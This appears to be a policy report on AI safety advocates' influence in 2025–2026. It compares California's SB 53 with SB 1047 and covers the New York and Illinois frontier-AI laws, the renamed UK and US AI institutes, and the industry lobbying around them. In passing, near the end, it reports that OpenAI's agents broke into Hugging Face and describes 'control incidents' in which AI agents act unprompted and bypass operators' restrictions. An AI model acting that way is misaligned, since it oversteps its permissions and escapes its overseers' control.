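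Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm as the third sponsor. SB 53's supporters included the state's labour federation, the University of California and several groups concerned with human extinction, such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

Anthropic, which had supported SB 1047 only cautiously, endorsed SB 53. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), it contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). Neither company appears on the Legislature's lists of registered opponents, so they may have relied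 on trade associations or private meetings.

No venture capital firm registered opposition to SB 53 either, although Andreessen Horowitz had written to Wiener to oppose SB 1047. Investors had less reason to worry about SB 53 because its main duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excluded nearly all start-ups.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They argued that it should cover dangerous models regardless of the developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with a powerful model. They quoted Newsom's own working group in support. They also objected to fines of up to $1 million for what might be a paperwork error.

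Wiener had already made large concessions by then. An earlier version of the bill required annual independent audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in an earlier *SB 53* analysis that this date was chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The September amendments removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered.

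### How much of SB 1047 survived

The table compares eight of the main demands in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, with the text of SB 53 that Newsom signed, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). A demand scores 1 if SB 53 kept it, 0.5 if SB 53 weakened it and 0 if SB 53 dropped it.

| SB 1047 | SB 53 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to shut a model down, before starting to train it | No equivalent | 0 |
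| Write, publish and follow a safety protocol | Large developers write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" | 1 |
| Before release, test for critical harms and take reasonable care to add safeguards | Large developers publish summaries of the risk assessments made under their own framework | 0.5 |
| Keep a model out of use if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No equivalent | 0 |
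| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large developers disclose how far they involved outside evaluators | 0 |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; most reportable incidents must already have caused harm | 0.5 |
| Pay damages, and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training (30% for repeat violations) | Pay up to $1 million per violation | 0.5 |
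| Protect whistleblowers, including contractors | Protect employees responsible for handling safety risks | 0.5 |

SB 53 scores 3 out of 8. That is still a gain for advocates, because the veto had left California with none of these rules.

A duty to keep a dangerous model off the market matters more than a reporting deadline, so counting every demand equally is hard to defend. One alternative is to double the weight of liability and of the three pre-release duties: shutdown capability, testing and safeguards, and the ban on unreasonably risky models.

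weighted score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

= [2 × (0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5) + 1 × (1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5)] ÷ 12 = 4 ÷ 12

Doubling those weights lowers the result to 33%, and tripling them lowers it to 31%. The weights are a judgement that no method will settle. Someone who thinks the ban on risky models was the whole point of SB 1047 could reasonably give everything else a weight of zero, and SB 53 would then score zero.

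The individual scores are debatable too. SB 1047's largest penalties were for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 instead penalises a large developer that fails to publish or report required information, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework. A stricter scorer could count liability as dropped, which would reduce the total to 31% with equal weights and 25% with the doubled weights.

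Adding more demands to the count changes the result less. SB 1047 would also have required computing companies to check their largest customers, created a Board of Frontier Models, and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. SB 53 dropped the customer checks, replaced the board with annual advice from the Department of Technology, and kept CalCompute. Including these three gives 4.5 out of 11, or 41%.

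### Does the signature show recovery?

The argument that SB 53 shows recovery has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advocates lost the fight over SB 1047 partly because of EA stigma.
2. A year later, the same senator and most of the same sponsors persuaded the same governor to sign a frontier-AI bill.
3. People who win a fight they recently lost have gained influence.
4. Advocates had therefore regained some of the influence that stigma had cost them.

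Nobody has shown that stigma contributed to the veto, so there may have been no such loss of influence to recover from. The larger problem is that winning after a defeat shows increased influence only if the two requests were about equally hard to grant. A lobby whose influence has stayed the same or fallen can win the second time by asking for less.

The removal of audits from SB 53 reveals more about advocates' influence than Newsom's signature does. His working group had stressed independent evaluation, and Wiener's bill gave companies more than four years to prepare for it, but the final round of amendments removed the audit requirement. In 2025, advocates could get a disclosure law but not a delayed check on whether companies followed it, even with support from the governor's own experts.

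SB 53's narrower demands could be a sign of reputational damage. Wiener and the sponsors could have asked for less because they expected EA's reputation to doom a stronger bill, in which case stigma would have weakened the bill without anyone mentioning it. But they also had an obvious reason to ask for less, because Newsom had just vetoed SB 1047 and appointed a panel to recommend a replacement. Their public statements can't rule out the influence of stigma, since they would have been unlikely to admit to worrying about EA.

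### Why the bill was easier to sign

Most leading developers were already doing much of what SB 53 required. The law's findings state that the major developers had voluntarily adopted frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice. Anthropic wrote in its support letter that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other companies followed, and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. The sponsors told legislators that the new duties were "minimal" compared with what companies did voluntarily. Companies therefore had little to gain from fighting as hard as they had in 2024.

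This explanation still leaves AI safety advocates some role. Sixteen companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish their risk thresholds, and people from the field had helped put such promises on the agenda. SB 53 made a voluntary practice harder to abandon, since a large developer now faces a fine for breaking its own framework. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. By influencing what companies did voluntarily, advocates may have made it easier to change the law later, although companies probably also had commercial and legal reasons for those practices.

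The working group also let Newsom present SB 53 as the advice of experts he had chosen, so he could sign it without seeming to give in to the people whose bill he had vetoed. The sponsors clearly understood this, since their letter matches each of the group's recommendations to a part of the bill. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) described the law as a way to boost innovation as well as protect the public. In his signing statement, Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

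Political cover and low compliance costs are enough to explain why Newsom signed SB 53, even if his view of effective altruism didn't change. If stigma was a problem, they also show that a practical way around it was to have a panel with its own standing make the case.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before Newsom signed SB 53. Alex Bores, who later ran unsuccessfully for Congress, sponsored the bill in the Assembly. In the version that California's committee staff compared with SB 53, developers had 72 hours to report an incident. They faced fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. The bill also protected employees and contractors who reported problems.

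Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and after amendments it takes effect in January 2027. As of July 2026, it had no whistleblower provisions or mandatory independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. New York's bill therefore seems to have started out tougher than SB 53 and ended up similar to it.

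New York is a second case of advocates winning a law but losing some of its strongest parts. It also makes a purely Californian explanation less convincing, because Newsom's working group had no authority in New York, yet the state settled on a similar law. Hochul may simply have preferred to match rules that the largest developers already had to follow.

### Illinois and compulsory audits

Under Illinois's SB 315, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and their co-authors at the law firm Skadden, calls this requirement a significant step beyond the two earlier laws. SB 315 also sets rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according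 to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Davis Wright Tremaine also says Illinois protects whistleblowers more strongly than California does, citing an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. SB 53 already requires all three, so the audits and the shorter deadline are the more important additions.

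If both additions count as kept, and the rest of SB 315 scores the same as SB 53, Illinois scores 4.5 out of 8, or 56%. If liability and pre-release duties count double, it scores 46%. Neither figure includes a shutdown duty or a ban on releasing dangerous models, because Illinois adopted neither. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check only whether a company complies with its own standards. A company with weak standards could therefore pass by meeting them.

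Even so, the main objection to treating SB 53 as a success does not apply to Illinois, where advocates got more than they had won in California. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to AnIntent (2026), which cites NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so that incident can't explain the bill's passage.

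Other things had made the Illinois bill easier to pass, though. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) traces a significant part of its text to SB 53 and RAISE, so legislators had less to draft themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, while trade groups complained about liability, unclear standards and the effect on open-source work. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimated California, New York and Illinois made up about 40% of the American AI market, which gave large companies a reason to want matching rules in all three.

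OpenAI's support is a change from its part in the fight over SB 53. The company may have come to accept outside checks, or it may have accepted audits against its own promises in order to avoid stricter rules. Because the two companies backed the bill, it is a weaker test of advocates' power than a bill the companies opposed would have been. The Illinois vote supports the growth claim, but it doesn't establish how much of the growth advocates caused.

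### California returns to audits

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on independent evaluation. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for organisations that assess the safety of AI systems. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

These two laws cover subjects that SB 53 does not, but they don't compel companies to do more. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as voluntary. An AI company in California can therefore decline an assessment under it, whereas a large developer in Illinois will have to hire an auditor from 2028. The two laws may matter more later, because a state needs competent auditors before it can make audits compulsory. The early version of SB 53 had a 2030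 start date because such auditors were lacking.

McNerney presented SB 813 as carrying out a main recommendation of Newsom's expert panel, so the panel was still giving AI legislation political cover a year after SB 53. He also said people had learned "just this week" that powerful AI systems posed real threats to humanity. Recent events may have helped get the bill signed, but the Senate had approved it 31 to 7 before July.

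The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's sponsor, AI safety groups as supporters and technology trade associations as opponents. It also describes how Anthropic's position changed. In 2024 the company wanted industry, government and academics to develop outside testing gradually. By June 2026 Dario Amodei was calling for mandatory third-party tests of the largest models and for the power to block or reverse a release on safety grounds. These measures resemble the central provisions of SB 1047, and none of the state laws passed since then includes them.

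### Whether opponents used the EA label

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies did not mention effective altruism in the long extracts from their SB 53 letter that committee staff reproduced. This is only weak evidence that the label was no longer damaging, because business groups had not used it in their SB 1047 letters either.

The supporters' identities are better evidence. The bill analysis listed the Future of Life Institute, the Existential Risk Observatory and Redwood Research among SB 53's backers, where legislators could see them. Anyone who wanted to call it an EA bill could have cited them. It still became law, so EA-linked support was not enough to defeat a modest bill, at least in California in 2025. A bill as demanding as SB 1047 might have fared differently.

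White House advisers first linked EA to state AI laws in October 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act two months later, and Illinois passed a stronger law the following year with votes from both parties. The attacks may have encouraged New York to soften its bill, but a wish to match California would also explain the changes.

The most suggestive sign of stigma is that the Center for AI Safety, which had drawn much of the criticism over EA money in 2024, is missing from both of the Legislature's September lists of SB 53's supporters. The coalition may have kept the Center at a distance to avoid another argument about effective altruism, or about its director's stake in an AI safety company. The Center may equally have had other priorities that year. Emails between Wiener's office and the bill's sponsors from the winter of 2024–25 would be the best place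 to find out.

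## The 2025 retreat from safety in Paris, London and Washington

In 2025 AI safety advocates lost the main US federal rule on frontier models, and the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Both institutes continued much of their work and were still testing frontier models by late 2026, though the White House had largely stopped the American one from telling the public what it found.

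### The revocation and the Paris summit

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the order's reporting requirements for frontier developers, a clear loss for AI safety advocates.

Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. It directed officials to review everything done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI, and write an action plan within 180 days. It imposed no new safety requirements on developers.

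Vice-President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned other governments against regulating the industry too heavily. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

The British and American refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration is weaker evidence of lost influence than it looks. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* describes the declaration as a pact on open, inclusive and ethical AI, so signing it would have given safety advocates little of what they wanted on catastrophic risk. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Someone worried about AI-designed bioweapons could have made the same complaint. The summit's agenda was a bigger setback for advocates.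 The Bletchley summit had been about severe harms, but the French hosts gave much more room to investment and the public benefits of AI, and they had planned their summit before Trump returned to office.

### How officials explained the new names

On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit ended, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name "better reflects the Institute's focus on serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also presented the change as a way to help "unleash AI" and grow the economy, and none of these reasons concerns effective altruism.

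The government said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Computing inferred that it would concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. But Kyle cited the international safety report led by Yoshua Bengio in a statement to the Commons on 24 February (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025), and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The renaming was therefore a bigger loss for people worried about discrimination, many of whom had criticised EA's influence on AI policy, than for people worried about loss of control.

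The UK government's press release on the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. Ministers trying to distance themselves from EA would be very unlikely to choose Anthropic as a partner, let alone announce the agreement in the same press release.

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had for too long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The full announcement, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), does not mention effective altruism, longtermism or the institute's staff. This omission is a little more informative than Newsom's in his veto message, because Lutnick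 had no need to be tactful about an office that the Biden administration had set up. White House advisers did not openly attack effective altruism until four months later.

Lutnick's list of tasks for CAISI was closer to what advocates wanted than his rhetoric suggested. CAISI would make voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign models and oppose burdensome regulation by other governments. The list did not include loss of control, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, still welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The group had a reason to stress continuity, since an office with bipartisan support is harder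 to close.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mostly about building AI faster with fewer rules, but it too assigned CAISI to work with American developers on national-security risks. It also called for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, which resembles one of the requests RAND's Jeff Alstott made in 2023.

A second renaming shows that the label matters little. In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the June 2025 tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

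### What the institutes did afterwards

| | Before the first renaming | Afterwards, to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British mandate | Evaluate the risks of frontier AI | The same, plus criminal misuse; no focus on bias or free speech |
| British money | £100 million for the taskforce it grew out of | Roughly $80–90 million a year |
| British testing agreements | Voluntary, with access before release | The same, though access was in doubt in September 2026 |
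| British evaluations | Included joint tests with the American institute | Include findings in companies' own reports on their models |
| American mandate | Test frontier models and write guidance | The same, centred on national security, plus foreign models and foreign regulation |
| American money | Up to $10 million | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years |
| American testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Both renegotiated; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added |
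| American evaluations | Joint tests of American models with Britain | Public assessments of Chinese models; a halt in June 2026, with exceptions |

The British budget is an estimate from two comparisons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American institute's $10 million at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Britain has almost six times the funding and over three times the staff, but its American funding figure is $15 million because it includes half the loan. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.) Both sources compare the two countries in 2026, so they don't show whether either institute gained or lost staff after its renaming.

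Britain's institute seems to have become more central to government. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their leading 2026 models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the American one.

But Britain depends on American companies for access to new models. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. The institute wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The following month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express'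 *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not name every model, so the institute may still have lacked access to some.

The American institute did more testing but had less standing. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The White House then made the institute take down the announcement of its new agreements. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order (Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

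The halt was partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which the institute released on 17 July, found that this Chinese model roughly matched the overall abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released seven months earlier. In October a partnership that predated the first renaming produced a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The public mainly lost independent information about American models. In 2024 the institute had published joint tests with Britain of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the models named in NIST's list of assessments since the renaming are Chinese.

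Politicians and security officials also made the most important decisions without much help from the institute. Transformer reports that the institute was only peripherally involved when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These were stronger interventions than anything in Biden's order. Advocates had wanted a government able to hold a model back on the basis of expert tests and settled rules, but these decisions came out of a contest among the president's advisers.

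The evidence from personnel decisions is mixed. In April 2026 the White House removed the institute's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His removal looks like guilt by association, but EA was only one of the administration's several quarrels with Anthropic. Paul Christiano, whose EA ties had caused the 2024 row, was still head of AI safety in July 2026, which suggests that such ties alone were not enough to get someone removed.

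Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and in November the institute still had no permanent leader. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three senior officials would move there. By November, officials had asked the institute's staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear this will let politicians alter or bury findings, while others expect it to bring the institute more attention and money.

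That same month, the institute returned to loss of control, the subject missing from Lutnick's list. It and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for what they call control incidents, in which AI agents take significant actions without being told to and bypass their operators' restrictions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists shutdown policies and outside auditors among the recommendations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three months earlier, which probably did more to put the subject back on the agenda than any lobbying.

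### The 99 to 1 vote

During this retreat, AI safety advocates got one result they badly wanted. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz had promoted the ban, and Microsoft, Meta and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

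Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, led the amendment, with Ed Markey and Susan Collins. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that the ban's opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Blackburn had first agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws, but abandoned the deal during the all-night session.

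The reasons these people gave were mostly about everyday harms and state powers:

- Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and driverless cars, and called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that shields online platforms from liability for users' posts (IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*).
- Markey said Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to enrich technology billionaires (Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025)).
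- Republican opponents worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).
- Some also objected that the ban put popular internet grants to their states at risk, as Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported.

None of these arguments depends on AI causing a catastrophe. Cruz had named effective altruism in a letter a year earlier, but he blamed the defeat on China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", among others. His list, as reported in Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, includes no AI safety organisation.

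The coalition did pay some attention to catastrophic risk, though. In February 2026 Blackburn, Cantwell and two other senators proposed writing CAISI into law and requiring safeguards against AI-enabled chemical, biological and radiological threats, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In June the House Science Committee advanced Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

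The margin is a poor measure of how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once the compromise had collapsed, and Thom Tillis, the only senator to vote against the amendment, opposed the whole budget bill. The outcome depended on whether Cruz could find enough Republican votes to keep some version of the ban, and he couldn't.

On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order in another attempt to block state AI laws. A president cannot cancel state laws on his own, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his officials judged too burdensome. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later that month anyway, and Illinois passed its stricter law the following year.

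### Which measures of influence fell

AI safety's political influence fell most over binding federal rules. The institute's testing agreements, the October practices and the framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) are all voluntary, so none replaces the duty to report that advocates lost in January 2025. Influence over the agenda also fell, in Paris and at the White House, and recovered only as AI systems became more dangerous in 2026.

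The British government kept its testing capacity. In Washington, the institute had more agreements and slightly more money than before, but its results reached fewer people and seem to have changed few decisions. Safety advocates still got the outcome they wanted on state laws, because the Senate left states free to regulate. They can claim only a small share of the credit, because many governors and attorneys general wanted the same thing.

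Access is the hardest kind of influence to assess. An executive order or a press release about an institute's new name would not show whether White House staff stopped meeting AI safety groups in 2025. Visitor logs and officials' calendars from before and after January 2025 would be much better evidence.

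## Other causes of the 2025 setbacks

AI safety advocates would probably have suffered most of their 2025 losses even if the reputation of effective altruism (EA) had not been damaged. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's AI order long before he took office. The technology investors who also wanted it revoked had money, allies in his administration and several arguments that did not depend on EA. But some of those investors led the attacks on EA, so its bad reputation may have helped them get what they wanted.

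### The change of president

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Trump soon signalled on the campaign trail that he would scrap it, according to Fortune (2024). In July 2024 the Republicans put the promise in their platform, calling the order "dangerous" and accusing Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Grant, in *Trump Will Champion AI as Top Economic Priority*, notes that the pledge appeared in the chapter on the economy, under "Champion Innovation". In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer, of the same free-market think tank, called the pledge a backlash against Biden's attempt to make AI law by decree.

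Trump revoked 77 other Biden orders and memoranda along with the AI order. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists them. They cover racial equity, climate, COVID-19, drug prices, labour and a presidential committee on the arts, and few if any had a connection to EA. Trump rescinded 19 more in March, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Rescinds Additional Harmful Biden Executive Actions* (2025).

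The dates alone don't rule out stigma as a cause, because Trump made his promise after FTX collapsed and around the time of the OpenAI crisis. The reasons his side gave are more informative. In *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the White House complained of burdensome requirements on companies. In December 2024, David Sacks told a lunch for technology investors at Mar-a-Lago that Democratic insiders had written the order for other Democratic insiders and that it would have mandated "woke" AI, according to an unnamed person quoted by Zakrzewski and Alemany in *Elon Musk isn't the only tech leader*. The account of his speech doesn't include a jibe about EA, although he had predicted the end of EA a year earlier and many in that audience would have understood one.

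The change of president explains the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI very well. It also helps explain the American position at the Paris summit, the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute and the December 2025 order against state AI laws. It doesn't explain why Congress lost interest in licensing in 2024, when Biden was still president, or why France planned to focus the summit on investment before Trump returned to office.

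### Industry spending

Lobbyists can persuade legislators that a rule is costly or unnecessary, and donors can get legislators to take their calls. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted the federal lobbyists who mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres in their disclosures.

| Year | Lobbyists working on AI issues | Increase on previous year | Share of all federal lobbyists |
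|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 5% | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 66% | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 40% | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 15% | 26% |

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI, but their figures don't fully support that conclusion. The number of lobbyists grew fastest in 2023, when AI safety advocates got their executive order, and much more slowly in 2025, when the order was revoked. Corporate clients accounted for 82% of the lobbying relationships in 2025, but those clients included Netflix, Walmart and the American Hospital Association, which lobbied on many subjects besides AI. Some lobbyists also worked against the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection from them, paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year.

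Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025 and nearly $300 million since the start of 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. These totals may include payment for other work, because firms don't have to separate their AI income from the rest of a client's fee, and they leave out companies' own lobbyists. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* gives companies' federal lobbying spending on all subjects. In 2025, Meta spent $26.29 million, up 8% from the year before, OpenAI spent $2.99 million, up about 70%, and Nvidia spent $4.95 million, up from $640,000.

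Three organisations with very different views on regulation spent similar amounts on lobbying. Andreessen Horowitz spent $6.24 million between 2023 and 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence. OpenAI spent $5 million from November 2023 to the end of 2025. Anthropic has spent just over $5.1 million since 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Yet senior White House officials and Republican aides considering AI policy regularly called Andreessen Horowitz before anyone else outside government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). By then Anthropic was publicly feuding with the White House.

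Donations and appointments probably explain that difference better than lobbying budgets. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $4.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC in the 2024 campaign, and after the election he recruited and interviewed candidates for government posts. Zakrzewski and Alemany found that at least ten of Trump's choices for important jobs had professional ties to Andreessen, Elon Musk or the investor Peter Thiel. One was Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The Milken Institute describes him as a key architect of the AI Action Plan (*Sriram Krishnan*).

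Andreessen and other investors pressed Trump to revoke Biden's order. But Trump had already been signalling the revocation for months when Andreessen first met him in the summer of 2024. The investors may have made him less likely to drop the promise, but they did not have to persuade him to make it.

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*, reports that the network's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, promised a "counterforce" to people trying to slow AI down. They modeled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported the moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected the month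 before the launch.

Leading the Future arrived too late to explain the revocation, the Paris summit or the new names of the two safety institutes. It also spent very little that year. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that the network raised $50.8 million in 2025 and had $49.6 million left at the end of the year. It may have frightened some politicians before it spent more heavily on the 2026 elections. One of its first advertisements attacked Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and the Revolving Door Project says lobbying by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and others significantly narrowed that law. Industry pressure is therefore a good explanation for weaker state laws, even though the industry failed to win the moratorium.

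### Competition with China

An official who believes the United States is in a race with China will see almost any safety rule as a threat to national security, because it could slow American companies down and let China overtake them. Trump told Andreessen at their first dinner that he wanted American technology companies to win a global race against China. A year later, Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

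DeepSeek, a Chinese company, greatly strengthened the argument when it released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day, as investors realised that DeepSeek could apparently match leading American models at a much lower cost. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. The alarm came too late to affect the revocation, but it may have hardened the American position in Paris two weeks later and influenced the AI Action Plan. Just Security reviewed proposals that businesses and other organisations submitted for the plan and found several common themes, including export controls to keep America ahead of China and federal preemption of state AI laws.

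However, fear of China can also be a reason for more government control. Export controls restrict what companies may sell, and the renamed American institute took on a new role testing Chinese models. The administration approved the sale of sophisticated AI chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with putting the race first. Officials may sometimes have used China to justify deregulation they already wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Sacks was equating calls for stronger safety measures with giving up the race.

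### An economy that relies on AI investment

The more a country's growth, share prices and tax revenue depend on AI companies, the more a politician risks by supporting a rule that might scare investors away. This worried Governor Newsom in 2024 and became a national concern in 2025. The day after revoking Biden's order, Trump announced a $500 billion project to build data centres. Gold writes in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that by the end of the year AI had become a major driver of the American stock market and Nvidia the first company worth $5 trillion.

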